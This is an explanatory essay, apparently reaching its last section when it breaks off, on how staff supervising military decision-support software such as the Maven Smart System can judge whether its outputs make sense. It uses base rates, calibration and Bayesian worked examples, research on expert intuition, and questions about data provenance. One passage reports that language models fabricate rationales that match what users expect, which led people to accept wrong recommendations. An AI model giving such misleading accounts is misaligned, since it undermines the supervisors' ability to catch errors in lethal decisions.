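# Human-on-the-loop oversight of military decision-support algorithms: judging whether an output makes sense

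## What a supervisor on the loop is asked to do

Military staffs increasingly use decision-support systems, software that analyses data and gives people findings, rankings or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Such a system may pick vehicles out of drone video, gather reports from many sources onto one map, propose targets or draft a plan. Commanders expect a person, the supervisor, to look at its output before anyone acts. The supervisor may be an analyst, a staff officer or the commander. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the software goes through its steps without waiting for approval, while the supervisor monitors the process and can stop or override it.

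*The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, published by Breaking Defense, reports a discussion among several generals about the human's role at an Association of the US Army conference on AI in Denver in November 2019. Brig. Gen. David Kumashiro, who worked on joint integration for the Air Force Chief of Staff, divided the job into a science and an art. The science was the analytic tools and the outputs of algorithms, which a staff can compare. For the art, he wanted a human, "at a minimum on the loop", who looks at the data and the algorithm's results and asks "does this make sense?"

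Kumashiro asked for a plausibility check, in which the supervisor judges whether an output is coherent and fits what he or she already knows. This falls short of verification, which means testing the output against evidence from outside the system that produced it. Kumashiro also asked the supervisor to look at both the data and the result, so a supervisor who sees only the result can do only half of what he described.

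Kumashiro was building on remarks by Gen. Robert Brown, who had recently retired after commanding US Army Pacific. Brown said that analytics might make up 75 percent of one decision and judgement the other 25, and that for another decision the proportions might be "just the opposite". The figures were illustrations, and he offered no measurements to support them. For analytics to make up 75 percent, he said, the commander has to feel confident in the information and know enough to tell that the data are good. The commander therefore has to assess the data before deciding how far to rely on the analysis, but Brown did not explain how.

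Kumashiro, also doubtful, asked what it would mean for people to comprehend and react to thousands of kill chains at once. A kill chain is the whole sequence from detecting a possible target through identifying it to destroying it. The only remedy he suggested was to put part of the commander's intent into the software beforehand, which would let commanders adjust the settings of their subordinates' AI advisers as well as give orders to the subordinates. Brown did not want leaders simply to click "okay" on whatever plan the computer offered. The two generals' concerns point to a practical problem, which is how to tell a check that can change the outcome from one that only records an approval.

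### In, on and out of the loop

The terms for human oversight come from weapons. Breaking Defense defines a human as in the loop if the automation cannot act without human approval, for instance to jam an incoming missile or drop a bomb. A human is on the loop if the automation can act by itself while a person monitors it and can override it or shut it off. Short-range missile defence already works this way, because an incoming missile leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. A human is out of the loop if the automation acts and nobody can stop it. The US directive on autonomous weapons classifies weapons similarly.

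One way to tell the terms apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the action doesn't happen. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless the person stops it, and with a human out of the loop, it goes ahead whatever the person does.

Even for weapons, the labels fit a phase of an operation better than a whole machine. Breaking Defense gives the example of the Navy's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. A human launches it at a specific target, but once the missile reaches the area, its own computer sorts through jamming, decoys and other ships, possibly civilian ones, to find that target. The human is clearly in the loop at launch, but it is much less clear what to call the human's position during the missile's final search.

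The terms fit decision support even less well, because the tool doesn't attack anything itself. A person has to give the order, which by the strict definition puts a human in the loop. Palantir, which builds the US military's main platform of this kind, takes this position. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters wire story, reports the company's view that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

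Saying that a human is in the loop can be accurate about the last step and still leave out most of the process. Before the supervisor sees anything, the software has collected and filtered data, ranked what remained and perhaps drafted a proposal, all without human input. Suppose it reduces 400 candidate targets to a ranked list of 20, and an officer accepts or refuses each of the 20. The officer is in the loop for those 20. For the reduction from 400, the officer is on the loop at best, and only if the interface shows the discarded candidates and the officer has time to look at them. Otherwise the officer is out of the loop for the 380 candidates the software discarded.

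Overriding a decision-support algorithm also differs from overriding a weapon. The operator of a missile-defence battery can watch an engagement begin and abort it. A supervisor can remove a bad entry from an algorithm's list, but cannot object to an omission without some reason to suspect it. Kumashiro spoke in Denver of the human "on the loop" at one point and of "humans in the loop" at another. Both terms may be accurate, since the same staff can be in the loop for one step and on it for another.

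### The path of one output

An output is a single detection, target nomination, assessment or plan that the system presents for checking. The invented example below follows the case of a truck-mounted missile launcher, parked at the edge of a wood, from the camera to the order.

A drone films the wood, and quite possibly nobody is watching the video. This is deliberate. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, has said that the early work on such software aimed to spare people from staring at a screen for 16 hours a day, growing tired and missing things. The algorithms would direct their attention to the parts worth seeing. People therefore watch only parts of the raw feed, and the software largely chooses which parts.

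A computer-vision model, which has learned to recognise objects from labelled images, then marks a patch of the video as a probable launcher. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes such a detection appearing on the user's screen inside a yellow box. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst may look at the picture at this point, but it already carries a label. Stanley similarly says of satellite imagery in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that commanders who used to wait hours for new images now get them within minutes, with target detections already marked.

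Next the software puts the launcher on a shared map with its other data about the area, such as radar returns, intercepted signals, earlier images and the positions of friendly units. CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting, puts the number of sources at 179 for US Central Command in 2024, and higher since. The many people who look at this map see a symbol, which they have to open to learn whether it is based on four independent reports or one report that arrived by four routes.

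The launcher now becomes either a target nomination, which is a proposal to consider it for attack, or one item in a course of action, a candidate plan that the staff compares with others. Stanley demonstrated this stage publicly in March 2026, as DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports. Three mouse clicks turned a point on the display into a detection, which then moved into a workflow. The system then proposed courses of action and helped identify the best asset for the strike. In CSIS's description of the same stage, the user selects a detected target, looks at the strike assets nearby and compares them on constraints such as time to strike.

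A supervisor then makes the check that Kumashiro had in mind. The supervisor opens the nomination, with its image, supporting reports and proposed means of attack, and decides whether it makes sense. If it does, the nomination goes to someone with the authority to approve it, who gives the order.

People may look at the labelled image, the map, the options and the finished nomination. At each stage after the first, they see something the software has already worked on. Stanley called it revolutionary that all of this could happen in one system, when decision-makers previously had to consult eight or nine. A single system is faster because moving an item between systems takes time, and it avoids the copying errors this introduces. But moving an item can also mean that another person sees it, and a single system may remove that extra look.

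The demonstration is good evidence of what the interface allows, but not of how many people examine a nomination in a real operation. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that the video misled viewers into concluding that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

### The tools and the Maven Smart System

Information about the launcher passed through several kinds of tools. Detection tools find and label objects in imagery or signals. Fusion tools combine reports into one picture. Targeting tools nominate targets from that picture and match them with weapons. Planning tools generate and compare courses of action, sometimes by simulation. Language models summarise documents and draft text, and the Pentagon offers several of them to its staff through a portal called GenAI.mil. Other tools forecast supplies, readiness and the movement of forces.

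These families give a supervisor very different things to judge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about how people will behave, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. An estimate of a missile's flight time is the first kind, while an estimate of whether an enemy brigade will withdraw is the second, though it may look just as precise on the screen.

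The Maven Smart System combines most of these tools. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in surveillance footage, and it now also tracks targets on shared maps and recommends weapons. A Marine Corps message quoted in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform that holds Defense Department data. An earlier message, the U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS* (2025), calls the interface a "single pane of glass" on top of a data-management platform, with components such as Target Workbench. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

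All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations by region or function, now use Maven for intelligence and operations data, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, after a war with Iran in which US forces used it in strikes on thousands of targets. If both figures are right, at least half of the September users had used Maven for less than nine months. The figures do not separate users who check target nominations from those who only read a map or file a report.

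On 1 October 2026 a new licence opened Maven to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. The Corps had already replaced its manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). A Marine supervisor who wants to check an algorithm's output against a human account may therefore find both on the same platform.

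Maven's administrative status is less settled than its use. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, a formal acquisition programme with stable funding, by the end of September. He wrote that this would ensure rigorous testing and create clear lines of accountability. The Marine Corps had already called Maven a "Joint Program of Record" a year before that deadline, so the label alone is weak evidence of its formal status. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) mentioned Feinberg's directive but did not report that the department had completed the change. By then the office responsible for Maven, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, had become the Super Intelligence Office, and Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who was directing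 Maven.

### Errors, base rates and confidence scores

A supervisor needs a few terms to judge any of these tools, and the launcher example can illustrate them. Suppose a detection tool examines 10,000 vehicles in a region, 100 of which are missile launchers. The base rate, the share of all cases that are what the tool is meant to detect, is 1 percent. Suppose also that the tool flags 90 percent of the launchers and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles.

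| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The 495 ordinary vehicles the tool flags are false positives, and the 10 launchers it misses are false negatives. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15 percent, are correct, although the tool finds nine in ten launchers and wrongly flags only one in twenty ordinary vehicles. Ordinary vehicles are so much more common than launchers that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

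A supervisor who examines the 585 flagged vehicles can remove false positives but cannot catch false negatives, because those are among the 9,415 unflagged vehicles that never appear on the screen.

In Denver, Brig. Gen. Richard Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on future armoured vehicles, proposed that "any information that the machine is telling us should come with a confidence factor". Many systems do attach a confidence score, a number for how likely an output is to be right. Coffman also wanted automation to be at least as good as a human, and noted that people scanning through a gunsight pick up only 80 to 85 percent of what is there. That figure accounts for what people miss but not for their false alarms. The imaginary tool picks up a much higher percentage, but roughly five in six of its flags are wrong.

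A confidence score can mislead in the same way. Suppose the developers tested the tool on 10,000 vehicles, half of them launchers. With the same error rates, it would have flagged 4,500 launchers and 250 other vehicles, so about 95 percent of its flags would have been correct. If the developers derived the score from that test, each flag might be marked 0.95, but in the region, where launchers are rare, the correct figure is 0.15. A score is calibrated if, among outputs marked 0.95, about 95 in 100 are right, and a tool can lose calibration just by being used somewhere with a different base rate.

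Real tools give outputs different scores, and someone chooses the threshold below which an output is not shown. Raising the threshold usually removes false positives and adds false negatives. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the 585 flags to 100, of which 60 are launchers. Most of the flags are now correct, but the tool misses 40 launchers instead of 10. The tool will seem better to a supervisor who doesn't know where the threshold is set.

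## What it can mean for an output to make sense

A supervisor can interpret Kumashiro's question, "does this make sense?", in at least five ways. The supervisor may be judging whether the output is coherent, whether it fits what they already believe, whether it agrees with independent evidence, whether its inputs and method were sound, or whether acting on it would serve the commander's purpose. An output can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest, and nobody can tell from a click on "accept" which of them the supervisor applied.

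### Five judgements in one question

Suppose the supervisor receives a finished target nomination for the missile launcher at the edge of the wood, with an image, coordinates, three reports and a proposed aircraft.

To judge whether the nomination is coherent, the supervisor compares its parts with one another. The coordinates should match the place in the image, and the aircraft should be able to reach the wood in the time given. This comparison can catch a swapped digit or a single entry that mixes up two vehicles, but it will miss an error made at the beginning. If the software labelled a crane truck as a launcher, every later line of the nomination will describe a launcher, and the parts will match.

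The supervisor judges fit with existing belief by comparing the nomination with what he or she knows about the enemy, the terrain and the last few days. A launcher reported on ground too soft to carry it looks wrong, and so does one from a brigade that left the area a week ago. Coherence and fit with belief together make up the plausibility check that Kumashiro asked for. This check is good at catching errors that clash with experience, but the supervisor will miss an error that matches expectations and may reject a true report because it is unexpected.

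Independent evidence is evidence that would probably look different if the nomination were wrong, such as a patrol's sighting or a radar return that the system did not use. Looking for this evidence is called verification, and it can help a supervisor catch the crane truck even when the nomination is coherent and expected. Verification fails when the sources share a mistake or turn out to be a single source, and sometimes no independent evidence is available.

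Rechecking the system's own data is useful, but it isn't enough to judge whether an output makes sense. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a security service whose software flags an unarmed man as a threat. A person reviews the video, sees no weapon and takes no further action. The review catches the error because the video is clear and the software misread it. If the video itself is misleading, as it would be if it showed a good decoy, the person may well make the same mistake as the software.

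The supervisor can also ask how the system arrived at the output. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) want commanders to ask whether the training data substantiate the system's conclusions. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work on German or Russian landscapes. Pfaff (2026) writes in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that most language-model planning tools cannot calculate terrain effects or movement rates, so a model asked for a march time will produce a guess. The guess may look reasonable. He also describes a classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but was responding to snow in the background.

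A supervisor who asks about inputs and method can discover that an output is right by luck, or that a tool will fail as soon as conditions change. The answers are less useful for judging the case at hand, because sound and bad methods both produce some right outputs and some wrong ones.

A supervisor also cannot rely on the software's own explanation of its output. Language models can fabricate a rationale for a recommendation, and according to Probasco and colleagues, these rationales tend to match what the user expects rather than the process that produced the answer. They cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A supervisor who finds the explanation convincing may think he or she has examined the method, after checking only that the explanation fits what he or she already believed.

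Finally, an output can make sense in light of the commander's purpose. Even if the launcher is real, the commander may want it left alone for a day to see which depot resupplies it. Wood and Rebera point out that a system may correctly identify enemy combatants as lawful targets while missing reasons not to attack them. They mention the "naked soldier" cases from the ethics of war, in which someone has an enemy in his sights and sees that the man is bathing or enjoying the sun. A supervisor who considers purpose can stop an action that is a bad idea even though the facts behind it are correct. But considering purpose does not expose factual errors, and the supervisor may even check a target less carefully if it would suit the commander's plan well.

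### How much a plausible appearance is worth

A supervisor can often judge whether an output is coherent and fits what they already believe by looking at the screen for a minute or two. The other judgements require outside sources, or knowledge of the tool or the commander's intent. When time is short, a supervisor is therefore likely to check only whether the output looks sensible.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what that impression is worth. It needs three numbers: the share of all outputs that are right, the share of right outputs that look sensible, and the share of wrong outputs that look sensible too. Let these be 90, 95 and 60 percent, which are invented figures. The chance that a sensible-looking output is right is then

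(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.855 / 0.915 ≈ 0.93

Before looking at an output, the supervisor could assume a 90 percent chance that it was right. After finding it sensible, the supervisor can assume about 93 percent. If only 10 percent of wrong outputs looked sensible, the same judgment would raise the figure to about 99 percent.

| | 60% of wrong outputs look sensible | 10% of wrong outputs look sensible |
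|---|---|---|
| Right and looks sensible | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong but looks sensible | 60 | 10 |
| Right but looks wrong | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong and looks wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Share of sensible-looking outputs that are right | 93% | 99% |

The supervisor recognises right outputs equally well in both columns, which differ only in how often wrong outputs seem sensible. Someone who knows the area and the enemy well will find fewer wrong outputs sensible, which puts them closer to the right-hand column. But much also depends on the kind of mistakes the system makes, which the supervisor does not control.

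The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. A sensible appearance multiplies the odds that an output is right by the ratio of the second number to the third. In the left-hand column the ratio is 95 to 60, or about 1.6, so odds of 9 to 1 become about 14 to 1. In the right-hand column the ratio is 9.5, so the odds become about 86 to 1. If the ratio is 1, a sensible appearance is no evidence that the output is right. An enemy who builds a convincing decoy is trying to bring the ratio down to 1. The ratio may also be close to 1 for language models, because their false statements can be as fluent and confident as their true ones.

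Independent evidence can shift the probability much more. If radar confirms 80 percent of true nominations and only 5 percent of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 16, and one confirmation raises the probability that a nomination is true from 90 percent to over 99 percent. This assumes the radar does not tend to err on the same objects as the original tool.

The check has to screen out more errors when most outputs are wrong, as with the launcher tool, whose flags were correct only 15 percent of the time. With the weaker ratio of 1.6, a flag that looks sensible has only a 22 percent chance of being right. With the ratio of 9.5, the chance is 63 percent, so more than a third of the flags that pass will still be wrong.

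The value of checking whether an output makes sense depends on how often wrong outputs look sensible, which is hard to find out. A staff that never learns which of the outputs it accepted were wrong cannot estimate it. A supervisor may accept hundreds of outputs in a row without discomfort, whether they are right or wrong, so a lack of discomfort does not show that the check is working.

### Identifications, plans and enemy intent

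The subject of an output determines what the supervisor can compare it with. Pfaff, a retired colonel and philosopher, builds his argument on this. If a model identifies a tank, an operator can go back to the sensor data and look. If a model drafts a course of action, nobody can know in advance whether it will work. The enemy's intentions already exist when a model assesses them, but they are in the minds of people who are trying to hide them.

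He borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. A puzzle, such as matching a signal to a known transmitter, has a right answer, and more data and computing power will often bring the staff closer to it. Intent, deception and the enemy's next adaptation are mysteries, which more data may not settle. For a mystery, the supervisor can still judge coherence, meaning how well the output fits with belief and purpose, but independent evidence will be thin or absent.

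Knowing the outcome does not fully settle whether an output made sense. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff notes that if an analyst concludes on good grounds that a supply depot is probably at some location, finding an empty field there does not show that the conclusion was unreasonable.

A staff can find out whether a system's probabilities are calibrated by checking a hundred of its judgements, but not by checking one. Wording also affects what the supervisor can check. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that reports that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases in which certain indicators appeared. The second lets the supervisor ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble this one. For rare events the number may be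 discouragingly small, since the record of uprisings contains hundreds of cases at most.

Pfaff considers two common grounds for trusting an output that nobody can verify, and finds neither sufficient. One is reliability. Computational reliabilism justifies belief in a system's output by four indicators: verification and validation of the model, its robustness in different circumstances, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgement about all of these. Pfaff objects that a good record gives little assurance in a new situation, and war keeps producing new situations. An output can also be accurate but useless to the commander.

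The other is the user's experience. When people have nothing else to compare a plan with, they tend to compare it with what has worked for them before. This can reinforce their biases, and it gives them no way to recognise a good idea outside their experience.

His case against experience seems stronger than his case against reliability. He accepts that a reliability approach is adequate for tools that classify imagery. Part of the problem with applying it to planning tools is that they often have no proper track record. Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, had ever been adequately validated. A record of a tool's performance in exercises would not prove that its next plan was good, but it would still help a supervisor.

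### Whether a staff could apply the measures of fit

Instead of these two grounds, Pfaff proposes asking how well the people, software and data together fit the environment they work in. He calls this approach ecocognitive, by analogy with an organism whose senses are imperfect but good enough for it to survive where it lives. He lists thirteen measures under three headings. Representational fit concerns how well the system depicts the battlefield, including its own uncertainty. Inferential fit concerns the quality of the explanations that people and software develop from this picture. Adaptive fit concerns how well decisions turn out and how the system changes in response.

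Some of the representational measures are ready to use. For anomaly detection, he suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the tool flags). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The imaginary launcher tool had a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.90, which gives an F1 score of about 0.26. With the higher threshold, precision, recall and the F1 score were all 0.60. The score more than doubles, although the tool now misses more launchers. A commander whose troops are within range of those launchers might well prefer the tool with the lower score. To calculate the score, the staff also needs to know how many launchers were really there, which it may know on a test range but seldom in a war.

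Engineers can also measure how often incoming data fall outside the range of the model's training data. A supervisor could directly use a warning that this has happened, because it helps show whether the method is sound for the case on the screen.

The inferential measures take more judgement. To score plausibility, the staff lists rival hypotheses, including the null hypothesis that nothing unusual is happening. It then weights the relevant factors and scores how far each hypothesis explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. Pfaff opens his monograph with a case that would suit this method. Software flags a group of armoured vehicles spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. The soldiers suspect a feint, or an escort for something valuable such as air defence, and look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one or the other.

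A staff could do this, and writing down rivals would probably help. But two officers may give the same evidence different weights, and the monograph has no common scale to settle the difference. The last inferential measure, action-guiding value, combines the others and compares the result with the commander's threshold for acting. Pfaff concedes that this measure may be subjective, because the threshold depends on how much risk the commander will accept.

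The adaptive measures come too late for the current decision. Pfaff acknowledges that a full assessment of output quality is possible only after the decision has been executed. He wants staffs to rescore all the measures in each cycle and watch the trend, which would be a heavy load for a headquarters under attack. He reports no trial of this procedure.

The scheme is more useful for deciding whether a headquarters should keep using a system than whether a particular nomination is right. He nearly concedes this when he writes that his approach helps less with telling better explanations from worse ones than with assessing whether the system fits well enough to produce good ones.

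One of Pfaff's design standards could even weaken the supervisor's check. He adopts Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz's measure of cognitive resonance, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. Tuning a system for high resonance will make its outputs, including the wrong ones, look more sensible to the user. If the share of wrong outputs that look sensible rises from 60 to 95 percent, the plausibility check in the earlier example becomes worthless. Pfaff also wants soldiers to question and challenge what the machine produces, which will be harder if developers have fitted the system to the soldiers' expectations.

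### When to trust an expert's sense that something is wrong

The arithmetic above does not rule out a supervisor who is very good at spotting wrong outputs, and many officers would say that experience produces such people. In 2009 the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who were known for opposing views on the matter, compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They expected to disagree about many things but found that they mostly agreed.

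In the 1980s, Gary Klein and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies. The researchers expected them to choose between two options, but the commanders usually came up with only one. They recognised the situation from patterns gathered over a decade or more, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out. If they saw a flaw, they modified the action, and if they could not fix it, they went on to the next most plausible one. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. A supervisor can test a machine's proposal in the same way, by imagining its execution step by step and looking for flaws.

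Experts may also know more than they can explain. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and drew out a list of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So a supervisor who feels that a nomination is wrong but cannot say why may still be responding to something real.

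In *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), the organisational theorist Karl Weick argued that people in confusing situations look for an account that is plausible enough to act on, rather than an accurate one, and learn more once they act. This describes a military headquarters well, but it is a better reason to act on a plausible account when the decision is provisional, such as moving a drone, than when it is irreversible, such as a strike.

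Daniel Kahneman had a less encouraging formative experience as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he got to know each candidate and could foresee how well they would do, but figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. The feeling of insight persisted, and he named it the illusion of validity. Meanwhile, the psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical ones, and found that the statistical forecasts were more accurate in almost every case.

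Part of the reason was inconsistency. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality-test profiles, and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scales. On new cases, the models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. Supervisors may be inconsistent too, accepting a nomination one day that they would have refused the day before.

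Kahneman and Klein concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Learning them requires feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to how good the judgement is. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

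An image analyst may meet both conditions. Vehicles of one type look much alike, and an analyst who regularly finds out what each object was can learn from that feedback. Someone who judges enemy intent is less likely to meet them, because the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour and the truth may emerge years later or never.

The supervisor also has to learn how the software usually behaves. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who knows from subtle cues what the animal is about to do. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no tests of it. They also observe that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. A supervisor's sense of how the tool goes wrong may then be out of date, and the many people who began using Maven in 2026 have had little time to develop that sense.

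Another difference is that the nurses stood beside the infants and the fire commanders could see the building, while the supervisor sees a symbol, a cropped image and a paragraph of text. The cues that would have alarmed an expert may not be on the screen.

### Rejecting a correct output because it is surprising

Supervisors can also reject correct outputs, because an output can look wrong when the supervisor's own beliefs are wrong. In the left-hand column of the table, 85 outputs in 1,000 look wrong, but 45 of those are right, so a supervisor who rejects all of them will be mistaken more than half the time. Even in the right-hand column, a third of the rejected outputs are right. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a general tendency to reject a system's advice when its accuracy warrants following it. A supervisor without this tendency can still make these errors by trusting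 his or her own beliefs about the enemy.

Pfaff takes an example from an article by Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair. Under accepted principles, Gen. Ulysses S. Grant should have kept his supply lines secure and stayed near a safe base during the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War. Instead, he left his supply lines behind, crossed the Mississippi without a protected line of retreat and manoeuvred between two enemy forces. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not see the possibilities Grant saw, yet Vicksburg fell. A staff officer who received such a plan from a computer would have had good doctrinal reasons to reject it.

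Pfaff acknowledges that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure, and we cannot infer from one success how many equally strange plans would have ended in disaster. But the example does show that a conflict with doctrine and experience is not enough to conclude that a plan will fail.

Supervisors can also learn the most from surprising outputs. If staff accept only outputs that match what they already believe, the system may save them time but will never change their minds. The soldiers in Pfaff's story of the scattered armour worked out what else would be true under each possible explanation of the flag and went to look, rather than accepting it as proof of a feint or dismissing it as noise.

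That takes time and sensors, so a staff might reserve it for outputs that look wrong. In the left-hand column, the staff would then investigate 85 cases instead of 1,000 and, with good evidence, would accept most of the 45 that were right. The 60 wrong outputs that looked sensible would still be accepted without investigation.

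## Checking the data behind an output

A supervisor who investigates an output has to examine the data behind it. For the launcher at the edge of the wood, this means asking who or what reported it, how old the information is, whether the location is right, what nobody observed, whether the enemy could have planted the evidence, and whether two of the reports came from the same source. Some of the answers are usually on the screen, and others require asking another unit. The rest depend on choices people made long before, when they built the databases or trained the model.

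| Question | Usually on the screen | Needs a query | Settled earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what reported it? | Type of sensor or report | How the source knew | Which sources the system accepts |
| How old is it? | Date of an entry or image | Whether anything newer exists | How often anyone reviews the record |
| Is the location right? | Whether coordinates match the image | Whether a second sensor agrees | Maps, and where the record puts the edge of a site |
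| What did nobody observe? | Seldom anything | Where the sensors looked, and when | What the training data left out |
| Could the enemy have planted it? | Seldom anything | Whether other kinds of sensor agree | Whether testers tried decoys on the model |
| Do two reports share an origin? | The number of reports | Where each unit got its information | Whether the software merges copies |

A good interface shows more about the data behind an output, but a supervisor who never looks beyond the screen can still confirm very little about it.

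### Source, age and location

A map may show a launcher with the same symbol whether the report came from a radar return, an intercepted call or a farmer's remark to a patrol. Opening the symbol will often show the type of source, but seldom how the source got the information. Only the patrol can say whether the farmer saw the launcher himself or heard about it from someone else.

The data behind an output sometimes comes from another model. If a detection tool's label enters the fusion software as a fact, the supervisor sees the tool's conclusion presented as if it were an observation. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes "cascading errors" that pass from one function of a system into all the later ones.

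The date on the screen also needs care, because it may be the day a satellite took the picture, the day an analyst typed in the entry or the day someone last reviewed it. An entry that an analyst reviewed last month may be based on a ten-year-old photograph.

How quickly data go stale depends on the object. A report of a truck-mounted launcher may be worthless after an hour. An old entry for a building can look safe because the building hasn't moved, even though its use may have changed. If 1 percent of the sites in a database change use each year and nobody updates the entries, about 10 in 1,000 will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten, though their coordinates will still be correct.

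Checking the location therefore means checking both that the coordinates point at the object in the image and that the object is what the record calls it. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, a US airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times (2026), the CIA had worked from old maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

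### What nobody saw, and what the enemy wanted seen

Seeing no civilians near the launcher is stronger evidence that none are there if the drone's sensors were likely to have shown them. Suppose the supervisor initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that civilians are present. If the drone would have revealed them 95 percent of the time, seeing nobody lowers that probability to about 5 percent. If it flew over once and would have revealed them only 30 percent of the time, the probability is still about 41 percent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the supervisor has to ask whoever controls the drone where it looked and for how long.

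CSET warns that sensor availability skews military data in this way, and that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces. Training data can also have gaps. The ICRC gives the example of people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers. A tool whose data do not account for them may put them at greater risk, and an operator could not detect the gap from a single nomination.

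Enemies also create misleading data on purpose. Developers of machine-learning tools must account for manipulated inputs that cause errors operators cannot detect, and the ICRC comments add that in war, unlike peacetime, militaries must always expect such attempts. The methods can be much simpler than hacking, such as building a decoy launcher out of wood. Checking a possible decoy with a different kind of sensor is better than looking at the same photograph again, because the enemy would have had to fake that sensor's data too. The supervisor can usefully ask how hard it would have been to fake all of the evidence in the nomination.

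### Two reports from one source

Suppose the supervisor starts out giving the launcher a 10 percent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Two reports then come in. Each is five times as likely to appear if the launcher is there as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 5:

1/9 × 5 × 5 = 25/9, which is a probability of 25/34 ≈ 74%

Now suppose both reports repeat one intercepted phone call. Once the first report exists, the second will arrive whether or not the launcher is real, so the supervisor should multiply only once:

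1/9 × 5 = 5/9, which is a probability of 5/14 ≈ 36%

The launcher has gone from probably real to probably not, although the map looks exactly the same.

Many cases fall in between. Two analysts who separately study the same photograph may correct each other's mistakes, but neither can see what the photograph doesn't show. If, given the first report, the second only doubles the odds, the probability is 10/19, or about 53 percent.

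Often the supervisor won't know whether the reports are independent.ּAveraging 74 and 36 percent to get 55 is then likely to give too high a probability. Suppose a source reports a launcher 50 percent of the time when one is there and 10 percent of the time when none is, which gives the ratio of 5, and the supervisor thinks the second report is equally likely to be independent or a copy. Two matching reports will then appear in 37.5 percent of cases with a real launcher, the average of 25 percent for independent sources and 50 percent for copies. Without a launcher they will appear in 5.5 percent of cases, the average of 1 and 10. The ratio is about 6.8 and the probability about 43 percent. This is close to the figure for copies because copies always agree and independent sources often don't, so agreement is itself a sign of copying.

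Copies can arise when two headquarters forward the same intercept, or when an analyst quotes a database entry and another tool records the quotation as a new report. Software can merge the copies if every report keeps a label identifying its original source. Without the label, somebody has to ask both units where they got the information, and the units may not know.

### The school in Minab

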